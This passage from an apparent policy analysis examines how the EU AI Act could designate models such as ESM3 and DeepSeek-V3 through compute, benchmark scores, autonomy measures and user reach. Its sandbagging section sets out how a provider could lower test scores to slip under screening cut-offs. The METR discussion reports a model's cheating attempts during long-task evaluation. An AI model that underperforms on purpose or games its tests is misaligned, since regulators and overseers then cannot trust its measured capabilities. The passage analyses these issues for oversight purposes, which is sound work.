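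Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality directly instead of relying on compute. They would test a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They would combine the results into one score, but they do not set a pass mark. This approach would probably not help to classify a protein model as general-purpose, because the areas come largely from research on human intelligence, and a model that cannot hold a conversation would struggle with several of them.

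### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3 is a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with the chain, the shape and the protein's role, which its developers call sequence, structure and function. It was trained to fill in missing parts of all three, so a user can give it part of a structure and a few keywords about the desired function, and it proposes a complete protein.

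Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe using ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein. When they made it in a laboratory, it glowed brightly, although its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with about 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale lets anyone download a version of the smallest, called ESM3-open, but provides the two larger ones only through its own interface.

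In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act should cover ESM3. Reading the definition broadly, they consider the model general because it can generate sequences, predict structures, identify functions and improve existing proteins with little retraining. Other software can also build on its results, and it has more than the one billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98. Once ESM3 counts as general-purpose, the Commission could designate it under Article 51(1)(b). For this step, Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on criterion (d)'s mention of biological sequences, which they take as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind, and on published research that presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design.

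They also cite Recital 110, which includes chemical and biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons among the systemic risks. They suggest it would be odd for the Act to single out these risks and then exclude a model because it does not use human language.

Even so, they conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act" at present. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is ambiguous, and the guidelines resolve the ambiguity against biological models by using language as a criterion. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, neither the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks nor the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models apply to it.

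ESM3 takes some input derived from human language, although they write that it receives no human-language input at any stage. According to the supplement to the journal version of the ESM3 paper, by Hayes and colleagues (2025), the model takes descriptions of a protein's function drawn from a vocabulary of 68,103 keywords, which the developers extracted from scientists' written notes. A separate small network can turn the model's predictions back into such keywords. This is still far from generating language in the Commission's sense, because ESM3 cannot use the words to hold a conversation or explain its reasoning.

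### Which version used 10^24 operations

Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest ESM3 as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. They conclude that even this version exceeds the guidelines' compute figure by a factor of ten and that only the language requirement excludes it. But their compute estimate is inconsistent with the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they also report, for which the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much.

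In the 2024 paper, Hayes, Rao and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The supplement confirms this and lists the other sizes separately:

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, as trained for ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | About one thirty-seventh |
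| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP | About a quarter |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About eleven times |

The true figure for the open model is even lower than the formula's first result because 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens in the largest model's training data. The small model processed fewer than half that many tokens, while the largest processed much of the data more than once.

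This correction weakens the argument most where it matters most, for ESM3-open, which Qureshi and colleagues focus on because a malicious user could copy it and run it on their own computer. ESM3-open fails both parts of the Commission's test. Even without the language requirement, it would fall far short on compute, and so would the medium version, which would have passed only the draft's lower figure. The large version would pass, but users can reach it only through an interface that, according to Qureshi and colleagues, includes safety filters.

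Whether ESM3 is state of the art also depends on the version. Qureshi and colleagues write that all three sizes have the same core functionality, and the three do accept the same kinds of request, but their results differ greatly. In one set of difficult design tasks, a protein had to hold certain amino acids in the right positions around another molecule. According to the supplement, after fine-tuning and with 128 attempts per task, the largest model solved about 66% of the tasks and the smallest about 19%. RFdiffusion, a rival protein-design tool, solved about 48%. A threshold for high-impact capabilities in protein design could easily include the largest ESM3 model and exclude the smallest.

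Designating ESM3-open remains legally possible despite the error, because Article 51(1)(b) has no compute minimum, the guidelines' compute figure is only indicative, and the model still has more than the billion parameters in Recital 98. But the Commission would have to explain why a model trained with one thirty-seventh of the guidelines' indicative compute is general-purpose, and why it is equivalent to models trained with thousands of times as much. The Commission would have a better case for designating the large version, whose training compute was about a ninth of the 10^25 threshold.

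### Whether the open model is dangerous

Qureshi and colleagues base their concern on a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a biological agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They reason that even partial help with several steps raises the chance that an attacker completes the chain. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. The chain also combines the difficulties of getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step.

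Peppin and colleagues take the opposite view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). As Qureshi and colleagues summarise it, today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and few robust models exist for measuring that risk. A better protein design helps an attacker little if the main obstacles are practical laboratory problems. The two groups disagree partly about how to count assistance. Qureshi and colleagues think several small advantages add up, and object that Peppin and colleagues would require a tool to change the outcome by itself. Qureshi and colleagues also cite researchers who consider it highly likely that AI will significantly help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

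The ESM3 developers' own tests support the sceptics, at least for the open model. The developers filtered that model's training data as a safety measure, then compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one that used the same compute. They scored each model by how well its predictions of the effects of mutations on proteins correlated with laboratory measurements. Filtering reduced the score for viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, no better than a simple method with no knowledge of the protein family in question. The score for other proteins barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Even the unfiltered small model did worse on viral proteins than EVMutation, a statistical method that does not use deep learning.

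Criterion (b) can distinguish the two models by the content of their training data, while criteria (a) and (c) cannot, because the models have the same size and compute. The Commission's guidelines do not let safety measures exempt a model, but a provider could present filtering as evidence of lower capability because it changes what the model has learned. The Commission could answer that prediction is only one of the model's abilities and that the test does not show whether someone could undo the filtering by training the open model further on viral data.

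### Four possible remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine.

1. The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it under Article 51(1)(b). They regard this as the easiest short-term solution. It needs no new law, but the Commission would be departing from guidelines on which it has promised to base its enforcement, and the provider would certainly point that out.
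2. The Commission could revise the guidelines. It could drop the language requirement, add an exception to it, or accept models that perform a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer to combine this with the first remedy. To reach ESM3-open, the Commission would also have to lower the compute figure or waive it for biological models.
3. The EU could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most robust solution but would require a full legislative procedure. The legislators would also have to change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which refers only to general-purpose models.
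4. The EU could use other laws. Its export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding them would restrict exports but not misuse within the EU. The proposed European Biotech Act could require risk assessments for biological tools, but that work is at an early stage.

The second remedy could also affect models outside biology. Scientists already use "general-purpose" for models that serve many tasks within their own field. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes ESM-1b, an early forerunner of ESM3, this way. If the Commission adopted that meaning for every science, developers of chemistry or climate models could acquire documentation and copyright duties even where nobody suspects a systemic risk. An exception limited to biological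 sequences would avoid most of these effects and fit the one example the legislators gave in criterion (d).

Any of these remedies would also come late for ESM3-open. A designation could require EvolutionaryScale to assess the model's risks and restrict further downloads, but it would not affect copies that people already have.

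## Benchmarks, autonomy and tools as evidence of capability

Under criterion (e) of Annex XIII, the Commission looks at what a model can do, whatever its size or training. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, test results are the most direct evidence that its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Act leaves the choice of tests to the Commission, as it does the thresholds for each modality.

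### What the criterion covers

The criterion starts with benchmarks and evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so models are easy to compare. Evaluation is a broader term that also covers, for example, experts' attempts to make a model behave dangerously and experiments on how much a model helps people with a task.

The number of tasks a model can do without additional training is a sign of its generality, but the Act does not define a task, so translating from French into Greek and from French into Polish could count as one task or two. The most practical evidence is probably the range of benchmarks on which the model does well "zero-shot", meaning without any worked examples in the prompt. Testers can measure adaptability, the ability to learn new tasks, by showing the model a few examples, or fine-tuning it on a small data set, and recording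 how much its scores improve.

Autonomy is how far a model can pursue a goal without human help. Scalability is less clear, and could mean that the model performs better when given more computing power to work on a problem, or that a user can run many copies at once. Tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, are usually part of the system around the model, and a customer can add them after release. Because the criterion includes tools, the Commission can consider the model as people use it.

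### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to turn benchmark results into a single number. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, released it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts. It is the researchers' own proposal, not Commission policy.

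The paper's method is designed to identify high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). It would also be useful for designation, since the Commission has to compare a model's capabilities with the same standard. The paper leaves open whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

They suggest six benchmarks and use four in their worked example:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten possible answers each.
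- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 consists of the 1,324 hardest questions in the test set of MATH, a collection of problems from US mathematics competitions, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

The other two benchmarks are SWE-Bench-verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, and MLE-Bench, which tests whether it can do machine-learning engineering. Both are more expensive to run, so the researchers recommend using only part of each.

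The researchers ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and combined the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces several related measurements with a smaller number of new ones. The method suits benchmark scores because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others.

1. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
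2. They standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by a measure of its spread, so that a benchmark with widely varying scores would not dominate.
3. They calculated the weighted combination of the four columns that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, which they interpret as general capability.
4. They rearranged the combination so that anyone can apply it to a new model's raw scores.

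With each score written as a fraction of 1, the result is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Subtracting 5.25 gives a model with average results on all four benchmarks a score of about 0. A model with perfect results would score 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' results on it vary least, so each percentage point counts for more. Once the researchers allow for this, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

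The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers on the border of the category. For illustration, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

### How reliable the score is

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models. The remaining 31%, which includes any unusual strengths and weaknesses, does not affect the score.

The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, only about 4% of the pairs of models changed order, and when they removed two, 6% to 10% did. But small score differences can still matter for a provider whose model is near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have overtaken GPT-4o with less than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

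The researchers describe their example as a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came third from last with −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The scores for Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, also look wrong. It has 73% on MATH-level-5, the same as OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview, but only 8% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers estimated a few missing scores statistically, and this may be one of them. Such errors can also distort other models' scores, because the weights come from the same table. The Commission would need much cleaner data before it could rely on the formula in a legal decision.

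### DeepSeek-V3 by hand

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good test case because training it took about a third of the threshold compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and a version of HumanEval, but not for MATH-level-5, so the calculation below uses the 66.2% that Hobbhahn and colleagues measured.

| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
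|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.759 | 2.60 | 1.97 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.591 | 3.27 | 1.93 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.662 | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| HumanEval | 0.826 | 1.98 | 1.64 |
| Total | | | 7.06 |

Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.81, well above GPT-4o's 0.99. Using only their own measurements, Hobbhahn and colleagues got 1.83.

The two results are close partly by chance, because the test conditions differed. DeepSeek's score is four percentage points higher than the researchers' on GPQA-diamond and almost six points lower on HumanEval. DeepSeek tested programming in eight languages, whereas the original HumanEval uses only Python. It also limited answers to 8,192 tokens. The researchers' procedure requires zero-shot questions, written reasoning before each answer, and an average of three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which needs one.

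The mathematics score makes the most difference to the total. DeepSeek reports 90.2% on MATH-500, a sample that includes easier questions. Using that figure would raise the total to 2.37, while a score of 80% would give 2.13. These totals are above the GPT-4o cut-off, so the uncertainty does not affect the outcome here, though it could with a higher cut-off.

The researchers also offer the simpler method of averaging the four scores. By their measurements, o1-preview averages about 0.80, DeepSeek-V3 0.72 and GPT-4o 0.64. The formula ranks the models in the same order, but the Commission would find an average much easier to explain to a provider or a court.

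### How the reference model changes the result

The formula ranks the models, but how many fall in the category depends on the reference model. The table applies five possible reference models to the 33 models, using the researchers' own measurements.

| Reference model | Cut-off | Models at or above it | DeepSeek-V3, at 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 11 | Included |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | Included |
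| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | Included |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 4 | Excluded |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | Excluded |

If Gemini 1.5 Pro were the reference, DeepSeek-V3 would miss the cut-off with the researchers' mathematics score of 66.2% but pass it with a score of 80%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, which would base it on legal, policy and risk considerations. They write that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. Both are now outdated. Because the legal standard rises with the best models, the Commission would need a much more recent reference model today, and DeepSeek-V3 would almost certainly fall below it.

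The method therefore cannot determine how many models count as "the most advanced", which the Act leaves open. With this method, though, anyone can see which reference model the Commission chose and which other models qualify as a result. A provider challenging a designation would probably dispute the choice of reference model before disputing the calculations.

### Screening in three steps

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing a model as soon as it did badly on one of the cheaper benchmarks. Their percentages are only illustrative.

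1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, for which the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive software and machine-learning tasks, and calculates the overall score.

In the researchers' table, only 14 of the 33 models pass the first step. Eleven of those also pass the second step if it requires both minimum scores, including all nine models that score at least as high as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 passes both steps comfortably. The screening would therefore have spared providers the most expensive tests on two-thirds of the models without excluding any model above the cut-off.

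The costs would be modest even for a small company. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

### Updates and saturated benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the thresholds and the test instructions every six months. A group of experts from different fields could help choose the benchmarks. The new threshold would fall between the scores of the weakest model that still counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest model that does not.

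That pace would be hard to keep up in binding law. If the Commission put the benchmarks into a delegated act, the three-month objection period alone would take up half of each interval. The Commission could update guidelines faster, or choose the tests separately for each designation, but providers would be less certain whether their models would be designated.

The updates are necessary because benchmarks become saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models came within one percentage point of the maximum. They suspected that HumanEval had stopped distinguishing between leading models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was close to saturation. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini had 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. GPQA-diamond was furthest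 from saturation, with a best score of 72%.

By January 2026, the testing company Vals AI had stopped running MATH-500 on new models. Its *MATH 500* page lists the top three models' scores as between 96.0% and 96.4%. The test would not count as saturated under the one-point rule, although it barely distinguished these models. The researchers would let the regulator assume a lower maximum score where a test contains faulty questions, and the Commission would probably have to do so often.

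Saturated benchmarks make designation too easy to justify. If the best model scores 97% on an old test and a much weaker one scores 96%, the two look equivalent, and the weaker model's provider could fairly object that harder tasks would show a gap between them. After two years of progress, the four benchmarks in the formula would be poor evidence on their own for designating a model released now.

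A scale that combines many benchmarks could last longer, because new tests can replace those that have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one such scale, and gives each model a single number for comparison over time. But even a good index measures performance on benchmarks, which can differ from performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

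### Deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model do badly in the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The provider could make the model worse at everything, or only at the benchmark where a worse result would lower its score the most.

The screening makes the second strategy easier. Without it, and with GPT-4o as the reference, DeepSeek would have had to lower V3's GPQA-diamond result from 55% to below 30% to fall under the formula's cut-off. With the screening, lowering the MMLU-Pro result from 76% to just under 65% would have been enough, because testing would have ended at the first step.

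Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would hurt the provider's reputation, because companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. They would also prohibit providers from training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. The regulator could keep some questions secret as an additional check.

The argument that reputation deters companies from understating their models' scores to the regulator is convincing for a company that competes publicly for customers. It would have to publish the low score or explain why it advertised a higher one. A company that sells privately to a few clients can show them its real results and has much less to lose.

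A related problem is weak elicitation, where a test fails to get a model to show a capability it has, for example because the model is given too little time, unclear instructions or unsuitable tools. A provider can do this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro because of a faulty test set-up, and that score would have ended the assessment at the first step.

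The researchers think detailed instructions leave little room for weak elicitation in question-and-answer benchmarks. They admit that weak elicitation is easier in tests of agents, where results depend on the software around the model. If the regulator got substantially better results using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's results would take precedence. The Commission could apply this rule because it can now run its own evaluations.

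### Dangers that a general score can miss

An accurate general score can also miss what makes a model dangerous. Another of the JRC studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), points out that a model with only moderate general ability might still help someone carry out a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. The model's combined scores in science, mathematics and programming would not reveal this.

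Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" system that combines general capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. The safety benchmarks would cover four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

Vanschoren considers tests for cyberattacks fairly mature, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money. Success in this test does not show that it could deceive a person. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of risk and keeps some of its questions private to prevent gaming. Many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

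Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren also recommends two tiers of tests. All general-purpose models would first take cheap tests of general capability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum would then take detailed safety tests, as would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, even if its general capability was low.

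This arrangement partly brings back the problem it is meant to solve. A model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at virology could fall below the general minimum. If its provider marketed it as an ordinary assistant and the quick tests found nothing, it would never be given the biology test that would have revealed this ability. A few quick questions on each of the four risks in the first tier would reduce this danger.

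A model may also do well on a safety benchmark either because it cannot help with an attack or because its developer trained it to refuse. The difference matters for designation because safety measures do not exempt a model, so the Commission would need to know what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. Conversely, a model that agrees to every harmful request but gives useless answers would fail many safety tests without having the capabilities that criterion (e) covers.

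Fixed tests cannot cover every misuse either, so Vanschoren considers red-teaming essential. In red-teaming, human experts test a model adversarially and change their approach as they learn how it responds. The results are harder to compare between models than benchmark scores are, but could give the Commission specific evidence of a dangerous ability.

### Measuring autonomy

None of the four benchmarks in the JRC formula measures autonomy. The best-known current measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

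METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and then has an AI agent attempt them. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take a human expert five hours, and the agent may finish them much faster.

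Time horizons rose quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in the six months between the updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend.

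The measure gives the Commission a simple way to express how far a model is behind. If the best models have a horizon of 40 hours and a model below the compute threshold has one of five hours, the gap is three doublings, or about 11 months at the current rate. The Commission would still have to decide whether a model that far behind is equivalent.

The estimates are much less precise than they look:

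- The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for them.
- The result can depend on how METR treats cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds … Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure was outside the range in which METR considers the test reliable.
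- Equal multiples do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR's tasks are also weighted towards work with results that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model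 can carry out long programming tasks alone, but weaker evidence that it could run a research project.

There may be no figure for models below the compute threshold, because METR has limited capacity, skips some releases and concentrates on the most advanced models. The Commission might have to arrange its own test, or use an older set of tasks that is still hard enough for the model.

### The same model with tools

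A score for the model alone can greatly understate what it does as an agent. In a question-and-answer test, a model usually has one attempt and no way to check its work. As an agent, the same model can run the program it has written, read the error message and try again, or look up a fact it doesn't know, with no change to its parameters or training compute.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests how much a test's set-up can affect the result. Without written reasoning before its answers, GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a working week in METR's test. The two tests used different tasks, so this large gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning and tools.

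Models can also rank differently when they use tools. DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the JRC formula (1.83 against 1.78). But on SWE-Bench-verified, where models repair real software, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 50.8% for Claude. A regulator using only the four simpler benchmarks would have judged DeepSeek-V3 more capable and missed Claude's advantage in practical programming.

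Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model in the agent tests the same basic tools: a command line, a way to run Python and a program for editing code. They argue that the regulator needs to measure only the differences between models, so it does not have to find the best set-up for each. This keeps the comparison fair and easy to run, but it works only if better tools would help all models about equally. A model trained specifically to use a browser or to direct other copies of itself would look weaker than it is.

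When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission would do better to compare it with other models in two tests. The first would give every model the same basic tools, and the second would give each the best set-up that customers can realistically build for it. If the model matched the most advanced ones only in the second test, the Commission could still count that result, because criterion (e) covers the tools a model can use as well as the model's own answers.

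## User reach as a ground for designation

Criteria (f) and (g) of Annex XIII concern how widely people and businesses use a model, regardless of its benchmark performance. A popular model can score highly on both while being far less capable than the most advanced models. The two criteria therefore matter most if impact alone can justify a designation, but the Commission must consider them in every case.

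### What the 10,000-user presumption establishes

Criterion (f), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, includes no such presumption.

The presumption settles only criterion (f), so the Commission still has to consider the other six criteria and find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). Recital 111 lists the number of business and end users as one item in an overall assessment. The compute presumption is much stronger, because high-impact capabilities are enough by themselves to put a model in the systemic-risk category. A model does not enter that category when its provider signs up a 10,000th business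 customer. Reaching that number also does not trigger the duty to notify in Article 52(1), which covers only models that meet point (a).

A model with 9,000 business users can still have a high impact on the market, but the Commission would have to prove it.

Criterion (f) requires only that businesses have access to the model, so a firm that opened an account and never used the model counts as much as one that depends on it every day. The annex does not define a business user or specify whether the business must register with the model's provider or can register with another company that offers the model. Criterion (g) is vaguer still. It sets no minimum number of users and no period for counting them, and it does not limit the count to users in the EU.

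The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest digital platforms, uses the same figure of 10,000 business users but adds other conditions. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page, a platform must also have at least 45 million monthly end-users, and either an EU turnover of EUR 7.5 billion or a market value of EUR 75 billion. The law also has rules for counting users. Prighter's *Annex C*, an unofficial copy, covers *active* business users and treats each distinct business account as one user. Under Prighter's *Annex B*, data from logged-in users is preferred for counting end-users because it carries the least risk of counting someone twice.

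The AI Act has no such conditions or rules, so a much smaller business can reach its user threshold. This is easier to defend because reaching the threshold has much smaller consequences.

### Small effects on many people

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the JRC's six external studies, tries to make reach measurable. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that if indirect exposure counted, every internet user would be within reach of the major models and the measure would be useless.

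Counting only direct users keeps the measure manageable but omits some of the people a model affects most. If a recruiter uses a model to rank 5,000 job applicants, the count includes the recruiter but not the applicants. The study also does not consider where people use a model, although a few users in a hospital or a bank could have more impact than thousands of casual users.

The researchers' main concern is bias. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is presented, which can gradually change what they know and believe. The change may be tiny for each person. But if a slanted model changed the opinion of one user in 1,000 on some political issue, it would change 50 people's minds with 50,000 users and 50,000 people's minds with 50 million users.

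The effects add up only if they point the same way. Random errors leave people with different false beliefs, while a consistent bias pushes everyone in one direction. The study's examples are mostly of the second kind:

- a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject
- a model that repeats gender stereotypes when it writes stories
- a model that favours US cultural norms and serves other groups less well
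- a model that gives misleading answers about climate change

These harms do not require frontier capabilities, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased. They also do not require an attacker, because they come from ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues admit that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" and that its risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But they consider it almost certain that reach is already causing harm, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

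The argument that a biased model with many users could sway their opinions establishes a plausible mechanism for harm but not the size of that harm, because it includes no measurements of how far any model has changed its users' opinions. To designate a model on this ground, the Commission would need bias tests of that model, and preferably some evidence that its answers influence people.

### Counting users

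The study proposes one count for use through a user interface, such as a chatbot's website or app, and another for use through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

| Means of access | What the company would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interface with accounts | Registered users who send the model more than N requests in a period | Few problems, since one account is usually one person |
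| Interface without accounts | Internet (IP) addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Users who make more than N requests | One API user may be an app with millions of users of its own |

A person counts as a user if they make more than N requests. The researchers would set N above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

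For APIs, the researchers prefer counting users to counting requests or keys (the codes that identify a customer's software). One customer can make millions of requests or create many keys, and a key is not tied to a particular model. Because an app can serve many people through one API account, they would also have the company that runs each app report its users. This would count some people twice, such as those who use the same model through two apps. The researchers expect the effect to be negligible, but they have no data to test this, and companies that report only totals could not remove the duplicates.

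Download counts would be easier to obtain, since Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, publishes them for the models it hosts. Röttger and colleagues reject them, along with social media mentions, search volumes and academic citations, because they measure popularity rather than use. A download count does not show how many people used the model last month, how many of them were in the EU, or whether use has since fallen. Closed models have no public downloads, and some of the other figures are easy to inflate.

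Surveys fail for another reason. The Act regulates models, but most people know only the name of the product. They may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on, let alone which version. Even if they knew, the authority would have to survey a large, representative sample across the EU every month or so to keep up with changes in use.

The study's three counts do not exactly match the criteria in Annex XIII. None of them separates business users from other users, so the Commission could not use them to tell whether a model had reached the 10,000 business users in criterion (f). Companies would need to report business accounts separately. The count of IP addresses also goes beyond criterion (g), which covers only registered end-users, but the Commission could still treat that count as evidence of reach under (f).

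### Monthly reports and two thresholds

Under the proposal, each company would send the authority a monthly file with one line for each general-purpose model it offered and a column for each of the three counts. The authority would then add up the figures for each model across all companies. The study calls these companies "model providers", a term it uses more broadly than the Act does, for anyone who makes a model available to users, including a company that hosts another developer's model.

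The scheme has two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report, based on their total number of users across all general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to a threshold based on staff or revenue because a small company can serve many people. They expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. The authority could later adjust it to cover, say, 90% of all use or the 100 largest companies. A company that crossed the threshold would have to keep reporting until it showed that it had fallen below it.

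The second threshold determines when a model's reach counts as a relevant factor in its systemic risk. The researchers suggest setting it in the millions of users. They expect a few models to serve many millions of people and most to serve few, so a high threshold would affect only a small number of models.

Nobody can set either figure properly yet because the necessary data does not exist. The researchers would therefore have the reports start several months before anyone fixes the thresholds or attaches consequences to them.

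### Three difficult cases

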